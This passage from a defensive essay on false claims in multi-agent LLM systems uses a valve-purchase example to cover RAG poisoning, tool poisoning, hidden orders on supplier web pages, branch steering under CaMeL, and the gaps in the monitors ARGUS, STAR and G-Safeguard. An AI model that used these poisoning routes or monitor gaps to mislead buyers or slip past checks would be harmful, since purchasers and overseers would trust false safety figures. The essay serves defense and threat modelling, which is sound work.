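| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The attacks were probably fairly easy to resist, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection. On a separate set of 112 tasks, running CaMeL for each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The drops were smaller for the two strongest models, at 13.4 and 0.85 points.

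Under Multi-CaMeL, untrusted data can still determine which steps in the plan run. Suppose the valve program recommends supplier B if its certified pressure is at least 300 bar, and supplier A otherwise. A false figure of 400 bar makes the program recommend supplier B. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation, because both outcomes were in the original plan, but it is all an attacker needs to mislead the valve buyer.

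Tracking the origin of data could still help with false claims if the operator wrote a rule for them. For example, the software could reject any number for the report's pressure field that didn't come from the certifier. This would block the figure from supplier B's website even if every agent accepted it. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without such rules, so their results don't show how well this would work.

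### Deciding who may write to the corpus

A rule about sources is only as reliable as the controls on who can write to them. The manufacturer could divide its knowledge base by who has write access to each part. Only the quality department would be able to add files to the certificates collection, while supplier uploads, maintenance tickets and old reports would go in other collections. The documents agent could search every collection for general information but take certified pressures only from the certificates.

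This restriction would stop supplier B from changing the figure with an ordinary upload, but someone in the quality department would have to check each certificate, and purchases from new suppliers might have to wait. It would fail if that person accepted a forged certificate or had a reason to help supplier B.

The system should also store each document's provenance, including who issued it. The upload software has to create this record, because a data sheet can name anyone as its issuer. The record must stay with the figure when the retriever splits the document into passages and when an agent passes the figure on.

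A label that covers a whole source can mark false content as trusted. Costa and colleagues give a search of a corporate database as an example of a trusted source, and a web search as an untrusted one. The manufacturer's knowledge base looks like a corporate database, but supplier B can upload files to it. If the operator labels the whole knowledge base as trusted, the false data sheet becomes trusted too. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES also treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. They found too little guidance on how to assign these labels in every system they surveyed.

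### Answering from each document separately

Controls on uploads don't help with the open web, where anyone can publish, and they may miss a false file in a private collection. An operator can limit the damage by dividing the retrieved passages into groups, having the model answer from each group alone, and combining the answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which does this. One version finds keywords that appear in many answers and has the model write a final answer from them. The other combines the model's predictions for each next word.

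The model answers from each group of passages separately, so a poisoned passage can't discredit genuine ones in other groups. For instance, a false data sheet might declare every earlier rating obsolete, but that statement wouldn't be in the model's input when it answers from the group containing the genuine certificate. The false sheet can affect only the answer from its own group.

The protection depends on how many groups the attacker can reach. Suppose the retriever fetches five passages (*k* = 5), the model answers from each one alone, and the most common answer wins. If one passage is poisoned and the other four give the correct pressure of 250 bar, the correct answer wins by four votes to one. If three are poisoned, the false answer of 400 bar wins by three votes to two. If every genuine passage contains the answer, the vote is safe only when the number of poisoned passages, *m*, is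 less than *k*/2, which means no more than two when *k* = 5.

In the valve example, however, only the certificate and the genuine data sheet give the certified pressure, so the other genuine passages produce no vote. The condition then becomes *g* > *m*, where *g* is the number of genuine passages that give the right figure.

| Poisoned passages among the five | If every genuine passage gives the pressure | If only the certificate and genuine data sheet give it |
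|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 wins, 4 to 1 | 250 wins, 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 250 wins, 3 to 2 | Tie, 2 to 2 |
| 3 | 400 wins, 3 to 2 | 400 wins, 3 to 2 |

For a valve with a certificate but no other genuine record of its pressure, one false data sheet is enough for a tie.

The operator could give each source one vote, however many files it has uploaded, to make the vote harder to win. Supplier B's three false data sheets would then count as one vote. Supplier B also issued the genuine data sheet, so the system could report that the supplier had contradicted itself, which is more useful to the buyer than the result of a vote.

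Answering from each passage separately takes more computing, because with five passages the model has to write five answers before the system combines them. It also works poorly when the answer depends on two documents together. For example, one document might give a valve's pressure limit at room temperature and another the reduction for hot steam, so no single passage would contain the limit the buyer needs.

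In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) try to avoid running extra models by using the activations of the model that writes the answer. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. Their program compares these with activations from known correct and poisoned answers. It caught about 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of correct ones.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false if attacks are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is poisoned. Among 100,000 answers, the program would catch 98 of the 100 poisoned ones but also flag 999 correct ones, so only about one alarm in 11 would be real.

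Tan and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. An operator who rents a larger model from another company usually can't see its activations. The test questions were about public facts, such as the name of the highest mountain, so the program may partly detect a conflict between the document and what the model learned in training. If so, it might miss a false rating for a valve that wasn't in the training data.

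### Controls on third-party tools

The rating tool could return 400 because the company is dishonest, because an intruder has changed its system, or because it copied the figure from supplier B's website. The usual controls work better against some of these causes than others.

| Control | Dishonest company | Intruder | Copied figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed software version | No help | Helps if the software runs on the manufacturer's computers | No help |
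| Review of the tool's description | Finds planted orders | Finds planted orders | No help |
| Signed replies | No help | Helps if the intruder can't use the signing key | No help |
| Second, independent source | Reveals a conflict | Reveals a conflict | Reveals a conflict |
| Check with the certifier | Gives the certified figure | Gives the certified figure | Gives the certified figure |

Anyone who pins a tool to a fixed version has to pin its dependencies too. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review and install updates regularly.

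The operator should review tool descriptions because they can influence an agent before it calls any tool (*SPA*, 2026; Jing, Hu and colleagues, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, 2026). CaMeL's privileged model reads the descriptions when it writes its plan, and FIDES treats them as trusted, so a malicious description could corrupt the plan that these systems protect. An administrator can remove any instructions unrelated to using the tool and save the approved text. The host should then block the tool if its description changes.

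Running a tool in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks it can reach, limits theft and damage. But the rating tool must be able to return a number, and a sandbox provides no way to check whether that number is right.

#### What a signature proves

The rating company signs a reply by using a secret key to calculate a code from the reply's exact contents. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that secret key and that the reply hasn't changed since. This would help against the malicious unit converter described earlier, because the buyer could still verify the original reply of 3,626 psi.

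The signature doesn't show that the company checked the valve. If the company signs a reply giving 400 bar, the signature is valid whether the company lied, made a mistake or copied supplier B's website. The signed messages in Paul and Nandy's defence have the same limit.

A signature is stronger evidence when the signer has the authority to decide the fact in question. The certifier decides the certified pressure, so its signature on a certificate for 250 bar is strong evidence that the certified pressure is 250 bar. It is not conclusive, because the certifier may have since withdrawn the certificate.

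#### When two sources count as one

A second source helps only if it is unlikely to repeat the first one's error. Suppose each of two sources has a 10% chance of wrongly giving a pressure as 400 bar. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do so is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the second source always copies the first, the chance is still 10%.

The operator should therefore trace each figure back to its origin and count the origins. In the valve example, supplier B's website, a distributor's catalogue and the rating tool might all give 400 bar. If the distributor and the rating company copied the website, all three count as one source. The certificate is a second source, so the count is tied, and the operator should trust the certificate because it comes from the certifier.

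Copying can be hard to spot, but the operator can ask the rating company where it gets its data and look for signs such as identical wording, shared spelling mistakes or a figure that changes soon after the supplier's website does. If the company won't explain its sources, the operator shouldn't count its rating as independent confirmation.

#### Checking with the certifier

The certifier is the best second source for a valve's certified pressure. If the certifier keeps a public register, the system can look up the certificate number, compare the supplier, valve model, pressure and expiry date, and check whether the certifier has withdrawn the certificate.

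The agent should take the register's web address from the operator's own settings, because a forger can print a link to a fake register on the certificate. If a certifier has no register, someone has to phone or write to it, again using contact details from a separate source. This takes time, so the manufacturer might reserve it for safety-critical parts. Either check can still give a wrong answer if the certifier has made a mistake or an intruder has changed its records.

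### Correcting messages between agents

Other defences try to stop false claims after they have entered the system. They monitor the messages agents send each other, then correct suspicious ones or cut off the agents that sent them.

#### ARGUS

Li and colleagues designed ARGUS for the tasks in MisinfoTask. It adds a correcting agent that monitors some of the channels between the other agents. It works in these steps:

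1. **Choose the first channels.** ARGUS looks for the channels that carry the most traffic through the team. For each channel *e*, it calculates Σ σᵢⱼ(*e*)/σᵢⱼ, where σᵢⱼ is the number of shortest routes from agent *i* to agent *j*, and σᵢⱼ(*e*) is the number that use *e*. It also tries to cover messages from as many agents as possible.
2. **Check the messages.** The correcting agent examines each message sentence by sentence for factual claims, gaps in logic and ambiguous wording. It compares suspicious claims with the model's own knowledge.
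3. **Rewrite false claims.** It replaces a claim that it considers false with a correction and an explanation meant to persuade the next agent. It also notes what the attacker seems to want the team to believe.
4. **Choose channels again.** Before the next round, ARGUS favours channels that carried many messages or messages close to the attacker's suspected goal.

In the valve system, the first calculation gives all six channels the same score, so ARGUS would have no basis for monitoring one before another until it had processed some messages. Three of the channels run from the planning agent and three run to the writing agent. Each carries one direct route and one of the three equally short routes from the planning agent to the writing agent, for a score of 1 + 1/3.

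ARGUS reduced misinformation toxicity by 28.18% for prompt injection, 20.38% for poisoned documents and 35.95% for tools. Misinformation toxicity is a 0-to-10 rating of how far the final answer adopts a false claim. Li and colleagues also tested self-checking, which prompts agents to review their information critically, and G-Safeguard, which isolates suspicious agents. The table averages their results for four models.

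| Defence | Toxicity: prompt injection | Toxicity: poisoned documents | Toxicity: tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.88 | 4.93 | 4.32 |
| Self-checking | 4.38 | 4.87 | 3.97 |
| G-Safeguard | 4.04 | 4.95 | 2.84 |
| ARGUS | 3.50 | 3.93 | 2.77 |

With ARGUS, average task success under attack rose from 70.8% to 78.0%, still well below the 87.5% that teams achieved without an attack.

Poisoned documents may be harder to counter because correcting one message leaves the shared database unchanged. Even when Li and colleagues gave the correcting agent the true facts, toxicity from poisoned documents fell only to 3.77, so the agent's lack of knowledge was not the only problem. Removing the false document would probably help more than correcting each message that repeats it.

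#### G-Safeguard

G-Safeguard treats the team as a graph of agents and messages. A graph neural network, a program trained to find patterns in connected data, identifies the agents most likely to be spreading harmful content. G-Safeguard then removes the channels that carry their messages to the rest of the team.

In Li and colleagues' tests, isolating agents with G-Safeguard worked almost as well as ARGUS against a compromised tool, where the false claim came from one agent. It made no difference against poisoned documents, where any agent could be the source. In the valve system, isolating an agent could also remove good information. If G-Safeguard isolated the documents agent for reporting a false data sheet, the writing agent would lose its only access to the genuine certificate.

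#### STAR

Luo and colleagues designed STAR to correct individual sentences so that the rest of an agent's message remains usable. After each round of discussion, STAR takes these steps:

1. **Check each sentence.** A language model labels every sentence in a message true or false, gives its confidence from 0 to 1, and writes a correction for each sentence that it labels false.
2. **Score the agent.** STAR adds up the confidence values for the sentences labelled false.
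3. **Correct the message.** If the total is above 0.3, STAR treats the agent as suspicious and adds the corrections to its message.
4. **Leave the agent out of the vote.** The team's final answer ignores votes from suspicious agents.

Luo and colleagues compared STAR with four other defences in the five-agent teams from their attack experiments. The Challenger and Inspector defence adds agents that question and review messages, and BlindGuard uses a graph much as G-Safeguard does. The table shows results averaged over three models and three sets of questions, with tokens used per question in the last column.

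| Defence | Task success: separate attackers | Task success: cooperating attackers | Tokens compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 30.3% | 1.00× |
| Challenger and Inspector | 47.7% | 43.3% | 1.40× |
| ARGUS | 49.3% | 47.7% | 7.66× |
| BlindGuard | 55.9% | 48.2% | Not given |
| G-Safeguard | 56.5% | 59.3% | Not given |
| STAR | 70.0% | 69.6% | 2.03× |

STAR had the best averages, although G-Safeguard sometimes did better on the logic questions. With GPT-5 Nano and cooperating attackers, G-Safeguard succeeded on 52% of the logic questions and STAR on 41%. The comparison also suited STAR better than ARGUS, because STAR's designers ran it on short quiz questions, while ARGUS was built for longer tasks.

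STAR correctly identified more than 70% of the malicious agents, but Luo and colleagues don't report how often it wrongly excluded an honest one. Its scoring method could make such mistakes common, because one false alarm with a confidence of 0.4 is enough to exclude an agent, and longer messages contain more sentences that could trigger one. If the checker wrongly rejected a hypothetical 3% of true sentences with at least that confidence, it would exclude the honest author of a 20-sentence message 46% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰). An operator should measure the real rate before using STAR.

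#### Why these checkers would miss 400 bar

ARGUS and STAR both judge claims using a language model's existing knowledge. That can work for a quiz question, but it provides no grounds for questioning a claim that supplier B's valve has a certified pressure of 400 bar.

Making the checker more suspicious wouldn't solve the problem. If 250 and 400 are equally plausible to it, then

P(flag | the figure is false) = P(flag | the figure is true)

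A checker that flagged 30% of false ratings would also flag 30% of true ones. It might reject the true 250 bar rating, invent a correction and exclude the documents agent from the vote. The one-sentence warning that helped agents in earlier debates has the same weakness here.

The checker needs evidence from outside the model. It could open the source named for each figure and confirm that the figure appears there. This would catch an agent that misquoted the certificate, but a false data sheet would pass, because the figure 400 does appear in it. To catch that, the checker would have to consult the certifier's register or the controlled collection of certificates. Luo and colleagues plan to add outside knowledge to STAR, but their results so far don't use any.

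### What the buyer must see before approving

CaMeL and some similar systems ask the user to approve an action when untrusted data has to influence it. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests can lead to confirmation fatigue, in which users approve them without reading them. Attackers can also try to deceive the user directly.

A buyer who sees only "Supplier B, 400 bar, approve?" has no way to find the error. The approval screen needs to show the conflict and where each figure came from. For the valve, it might look like this:

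| Question | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| What does the line need? | A certified pressure of at least 300 bar |
| Do the sources agree? | No: 250 bar and 400 bar |
| Where does 250 come from? | The certificate, with the relevant passage and a link; the quality department uploaded it |
| Where does 400 come from? | Supplier B's website and the rating tool, which copies that website |
| How many independent sources support 400? | One, and it is the seller |
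| What has nobody checked? | The certifier's register |

Ordinary software should fill in this table from the system's records. If the writing agent produced it, the same false document that misled the agent could mislead the buyer. For example, a planted data sheet might claim that the quality department had verified the rating, and the agent might repeat this as fact. *Operationalizing CaMeL* describes a similar risk, in which an agent's summary passes a hidden instruction from a PDF to a person, who follows it. The screen should clearly separate the system's records from text an agent wrote.

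The operator also has to limit how often it asks buyers to check a figure. A purchase might involve 30 figures, and checking each one for two minutes would take an hour, so most buyers would soon stop doing it properly. The system could require a check only when sources conflict or when an error in the figure could cause an accident, as with the certified pressure. Checking only conflicts would miss the attack if every source the system consulted gave 400 bar, so for safety-critical parts the buyer should see the certifier's answer even when all the other sources agree.

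The buyer must also be able to postpone the purchase. If the register is unavailable and the production line is waiting for a valve, "approve" and "reject" may both look like bad choices. With a third option, the buyer could send the question to an engineer, who can contact the certifier before anyone orders the valve.

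## Writing and ranking the threats for one deployment

The valve system faces more threats than its operator can deal with at once. A false pressure figure could arrive through a web page, a data sheet, a rating or a saved note, and every control costs money or takes up buyers' time. The operator needs a written list of the threats and a way to decide which to tackle first.

### One line per threat

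A threat model is easier to check if it is a table with one row per threat and the same columns filled in for each. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a table like this for attacks on agents in general, with columns that include the attacker's entry point, goals, preconditions and how long the attack persists. A table for false claims should also show whether the planted text contains an instruction or only a claim, because that determines which controls can work. Each row should also name an owner who has the authority to put the control in place.

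Here are three lines for the valve system.

| Attacker | Entry point | Order or assertion | What must go right for the attacker | Harm | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier B | Its own website | Both: a visible claim of 400 bar and a hidden order to prefer this page | The web agent finds the page, and the writing agent prefers it to the certificate | A 250-bar valve in a 300-bar line | Filter out hidden orders; take certified pressures only from the certifier | Head of purchasing |
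| Supplier B | Supplier portal | Assertion: a data sheet gives 400 bar | The documents agent retrieves the sheet, and the writing agent prefers it to the certificate | The same | Keep supplier uploads out of the certificates collection | Quality manager |
| Dishonest rating company | The rating tool's reply | Assertion: inflated pressures for suppliers that pay | The data agent passes the figure on, and nobody compares it with a certificate | Wrong parts in many purchases | Check certificates with the issuer | Manager of the rating contract |

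The fourth column should be specific enough to test. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest drawing each attack as a graph, with an arrow for each step from the attacker's text to the harm. Each arrow is labelled with the technique and its precondition, and the graph marks where a defence could stop the attack. For the supplier portal, the arrows would run from the upload to the index, then to the documents agent, the writing agent and the buyer. When several attacks share a step, one control there can stop them all. The three attacks in the table share only the last step, where the buyer approves the purchase.

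The operator should also write down the assumptions behind the table, such as that only the quality department can change the certificates collection. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include private document stores and the software that indexes them among the components that everything else depends on. In the valve system, the supplier portal lets an outsider write to one of those stores. If any assumption turns out to be false, the operator needs to add another line to the table.

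### What the standard lists supply

Three public references can help an operator identify threats. They offer names, categories and descriptions of attackers, but cover plain false content unevenly.

#### OWASP

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, released its list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) contains ten categories, coded ASI01 to ASI10, and gives a real incident or exploit for most of them.

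The closest category to the valve example is ASI06, memory and context poisoning. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) includes in this category attacks that plant false knowledge in memory or in a RAG system's document store. ASI04 covers compromised tools, ASI08 covers errors that spread from agent to agent, and ASI09 covers people who trust an agent too much. In Sotiropoulos's example of ASI09, a poisoned memory entry influences an assistant's check of a supplier payment. The assistant calls the payment safe because it has "verified" the policy requirements, and a finance worker approves the fraudulent payment.

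One false data sheet could therefore fall under ASI06 when the agent retrieves it, ASI08 when the figure spreads and ASI09 when the buyer approves it. These are stages of one attack, so an operator who listed them separately would count the same threat three times.

Plain false claims fit these categories, but the published examples often involve instructions. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, illustrates the category with MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco found in the coding agent Claude Code. After a developer copied a software project and agreed to install a package, planted instructions reached the agent's memory and influenced its work on other projects. Anthropic has since blocked that method of attack. A reader who knew only this example might look for instructions in memory and overlook a false pressure value.

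OWASP also has a separate list for applications built on language models, updated in August (OWASP, 2026). Misinformation ranks seventh, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The 2025 edition defined that risk as false but credible output that misleads users, which need not involve an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection ranks first despite relatively few recorded incidents. The order reflects many practitioners' judgement about many systems, so it can't replace a ranking for one purchasing system.

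#### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It is more explicit about false content than OWASP's list. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* states that the planted material may be false or misleading information, injected instructions or both. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) uses similar terms to describe the poisoning of data that an agent reads through a tool.

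The catalogue separates causes that look identical to the data agent. If the rating company deliberately alters its reply, the technique is tool poisoning. If someone corrupts the data that an honest tool reads, it is tool data poisoning. A page that an agent fetches directly from supplier B's website may fall under a third technique, drive-by compromise. An operator who looked up only the separate entry for "RAG poisoning" would miss all three.

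The catalogue may also include threats missing from the table. In MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection*, an attacker hides a fake document inside a genuine one, and the model mistakes the fake for a separate search result. Supplier B could use this to make one data sheet look like a data sheet and a certificate, which would defeat a rule that counts sources unless the software, rather than the model, counted the files.

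ATLAS grades each technique by the evidence for it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. ATLAS grades tool data poisoning as only feasible and the rug pull as realized. The grades don't measure how likely an attack is, since one real incident is enough for the top grade. The single grade for tool data poisoning also covers both false figures and hidden instructions.

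#### NIST AI 100-2

NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 2025 edition classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage at which they occur. The most relevant capability here is resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that a generative model takes in while running. Supplier B has this control over its own website and, through the portal, part of the knowledge base.

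This term applies to plain false content because it describes what the attacker can change, regardless of what the text contains. But the operator can't learn from a taxonomy of capabilities whether anyone checks a supplier's uploads.

### A chain of probabilities

To rank the three threats, the operator can estimate how many wrong purchases each would cause in a year. A false claim has to pass five steps. Someone places it, an agent reads it, the agent believes it, it reaches the final answer, and the buyer misses the error. With *N* purchases exposed in a year, the expected number of wrong decisions is

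*N* × P(placed) × P(read | placed) × P(believed | read) × P(in the answer | believed) × P(missed | in the answer)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability applies only to cases that have passed the previous step, so the operator can multiply them. The probabilities and purchase numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Route | Placed | Read | Believed | In the answer | Missed | Chance per purchase |
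|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| Knowledge base | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.050 |
| Rating tool | 0.02 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.010 |

The rating tool can affect far more purchases than supplier B's web page and data sheet, even though at this point it looks least dangerous and the knowledge base most. The manufacturer uses the tool for 500 purchases a year, and a dishonest company could inflate figures for any of them. The web page and data sheet affect only the five of those purchases that involve supplier B's valve.

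| Route | Chance per purchase | Purchases exposed a year | Expected wrong decisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 0.029 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Knowledge base | 0.050 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Rating tool | 0.010 | 500 | 5.0 |

The least likely attack now ranks first, with 20 times the expected number of wrong decisions of the next one.

The average of five a year combines two possible outcomes. Under these assumptions, there is a 98% chance that the company is honest and the tool causes none, and a 2% chance that the company is dishonest all year and the tool causes about 252 (500 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9). The manufacturer could go many years without a problem and wrongly conclude that the threat was small.

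The count also gives every wrong decision the same weight. Most of the 500 purchases may be for parts where an inflated rating wastes a little money, while a wrong valve in the 300-bar line could injure someone. If a wrong valve does more than about 25 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the knowledge base ranks above the rating tool. The operator should therefore rank threats by expected harm as well as by number, or at least count safety-critical purchases separately.

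The sum of the three results is only an approximation. It can be too high because it counts twice any purchase that goes wrong through two routes. It can also be too low, because a web page and a data sheet that both give 400 bar make each other more believable.

### Comparing two controls

Suppose the operator can add only one of two controls. The first is a filter for hidden instructions, which halves the chance that an agent accepts the false information on supplier B's web page. It has no effect on the other two routes, where the text contains only a false figure. The second is to check each certificate with its issuer, which cuts the chance that the buyer misses the error to 0.1 on all three routes.

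| Route | No new control | Instruction filter | Certificate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Knowledge base | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Rating tool | 5.04 | 5.04 | 0.56 |
| Total | 5.44 | 5.36 | 0.61 |

The filter reduces the total by about 1%, and the certificate check reduces it by 89%. Even a filter that blocked the web page completely would reduce the total by less than 3%. The filter may still be worth having to prevent theft or other harmful actions, which this calculation leaves out.

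However, the check takes more time, about 83 hours a year for 500 purchases at ten minutes each. The manufacturer could check only the five valve purchases, but that would reduce the expected number of wrong decisions by just 7%, because most wrong decisions involve other parts. If a wrong valve costs 50 times as much as an ordinary mistake, though, those five checks would reduce the expected cost by about 72%. The value of the limited check therefore depends almost entirely on how much worse the operator considers a dangerous error than an ordinary one.

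### Where the numbers could come from

Published studies can inform the middle of the chain better than its ends.

| Step | What published work offers | What the operator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Placed | Counts of attempts, but rarely the share of possible attackers who try | Who can upload, and how often past uploads contradicted a certificate |
| Read | Rates for particular search systems and questions | How often the system's own agents retrieve a planted test document |
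| Believed | Rates that vary widely with the model and the text | The result with its own model and its own kind of facts |
| In the answer | Experiments on teams with other layouts and tasks | The result from a full run of its own system |
| Missed | Very little, because most agent studies stop at the system's output | How many known errors buyers catch in practice reports |

The first step is hard to estimate because a count of attacks doesn't give the chance that one particular supplier or provider will attack. Microsoft found 31 companies that tried to plant promotional notes in assistants' memories, but didn't count the companies that could have tried and didn't. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use. The backdoor was available for three hours in March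 2026, during which there were nearly 47,000 downloads. The case shows that an intruder can reach many users through one trusted component, but it can't be used to estimate how often a rating company lies. The 0.02 in the example would have to be based on the company's contract, reputation and past accuracy.

An operator can also misuse a published rate by putting it in the wrong column. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) collects success rates from eight studies, ranging from at least 50% to 100%. It gives 90% for retrieval poisoning, citing the PoisonedRAG study. That experiment began with the false texts already in the corpus and ended with the final reply, so the rate covers the read, believed and in-the-answer steps together.

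If the operator entered 0.9 under "believed" and left the other columns alone, the estimate for the knowledge base would be 0.32 wrong decisions a year, but this counts some of the attacker's failures twice. The 0.9 should replace all three columns, which gives 1.08. Neither figure would be reliable for the valve system, because the experiment used older models and five planted texts per question.

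For the last step, the operator could give buyers 40 practice reports that each contain one known error. If buyers missed 32 of the errors, the estimated miss rate would be 0.8, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. Buyers may be more careful if they know it's a test, so the real miss rate could be higher.

### When the guesses change

The operator doesn't need precise probabilities if the ranking stays the same across all plausible values. In the example, the rating tool ranks first by number of wrong decisions unless the chance that the company is dishonest falls below 1 in 1,000, so an operator who can't say whether that chance is 1% or 5% can still act on the ranking.

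Other changes matter more. The table recalculates the three results with one assumption changed at a time.

| Changed assumption | Web page | Knowledge base | Rating tool | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.25 | 5.0 | Rating tool |
| The company is dishonest with a chance of 0.0005 instead of 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.13 | Knowledge base |
| The company falsifies only supplier B's valve, so five purchases are exposed | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Knowledge base |
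| Three planted web sources support one another | 0.54 | 0.25 | 5.0 | Rating tool |
| A wrong valve costs 50 times as much as an ordinary mistake (results in ordinary mistakes) | 7.2 | 12.6 | 7.5 | Knowledge base |

The fourth row uses the 37.2% success rate that Chen and colleagues measured for three planted pages that supported one another. That rate replaces both "believed" and "in the answer" for the web page, which then ranks above the knowledge base. Their test concerned product recommendations, so the rate is only a rough estimate for a question about a pressure rating.

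The third row shows why the causes of a false rating need separate lines. An honest company that copies supplier B's website exposes only five purchases, but copying is probably much more likely than deliberate fraud. If the chance of copying were 0.3 and the tool's other probabilities stayed the same, copying would cause about 0.76 wrong decisions a year, three times as many as the knowledge base.

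### Signs of a poor threat model

Someone who has to judge a threat model can spot many weaknesses without knowing the system well:

- A line names only a technique and a score, such as "prompt injection: high". It should name who would do it, where they would write and what they would gain.
- Every line involves an order. The model then has no entry for a data sheet that is simply wrong.
- The threats follow the order of OWASP's list, even though the system may have no shared memory or may depend heavily on one tool.
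- Each line has "human review" as its control, with no account of what the reviewer sees or how many figures they must check.
- A probability comes from a paper that measured something else, such as stolen keys, or has no stated source.
- The rating company has one line marked "trusted supplier", which leaves out intruders and copied data.
- One security team owns every control, including those that only the purchasing or quality department can carry out.

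A single total score can hide the same problems. If two reviewers disagree about a score of 12 out of 25, they may not know what they disagree about. With the chain of probabilities, one reviewer can say that the buyer would catch the error more often than the other thinks, and they can test that claim.

### When to revise it

The operator should review the threats regularly, but some changes should prompt an immediate review. A new tool, a new group of people who can upload files, or a memory that users begin to share each creates an entry point or widens an existing one. The rating company might change owners or data sources, which would alter the chance of a false reply without any change to the manufacturer's software.

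Replacing the model requires new tests of "believed" and "in the answer", because models differ widely in how readily they accept planted pages. Changes in how people use the system also alter the estimates. If the manufacturer starts approving small orders automatically, "missed" rises to 1 for those orders. If it starts using the rating tool for 2,000 purchases a year, the expected number of wrong decisions through that route quadruples.

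The operator should also revise the threat model after an incident, or after someone catches a false figure in time. If a buyer notices a 400-bar data sheet just before placing an order, the claim has already passed four of the five steps. The operator should find out how it passed each one, correct the estimates and search for other files from the same source.
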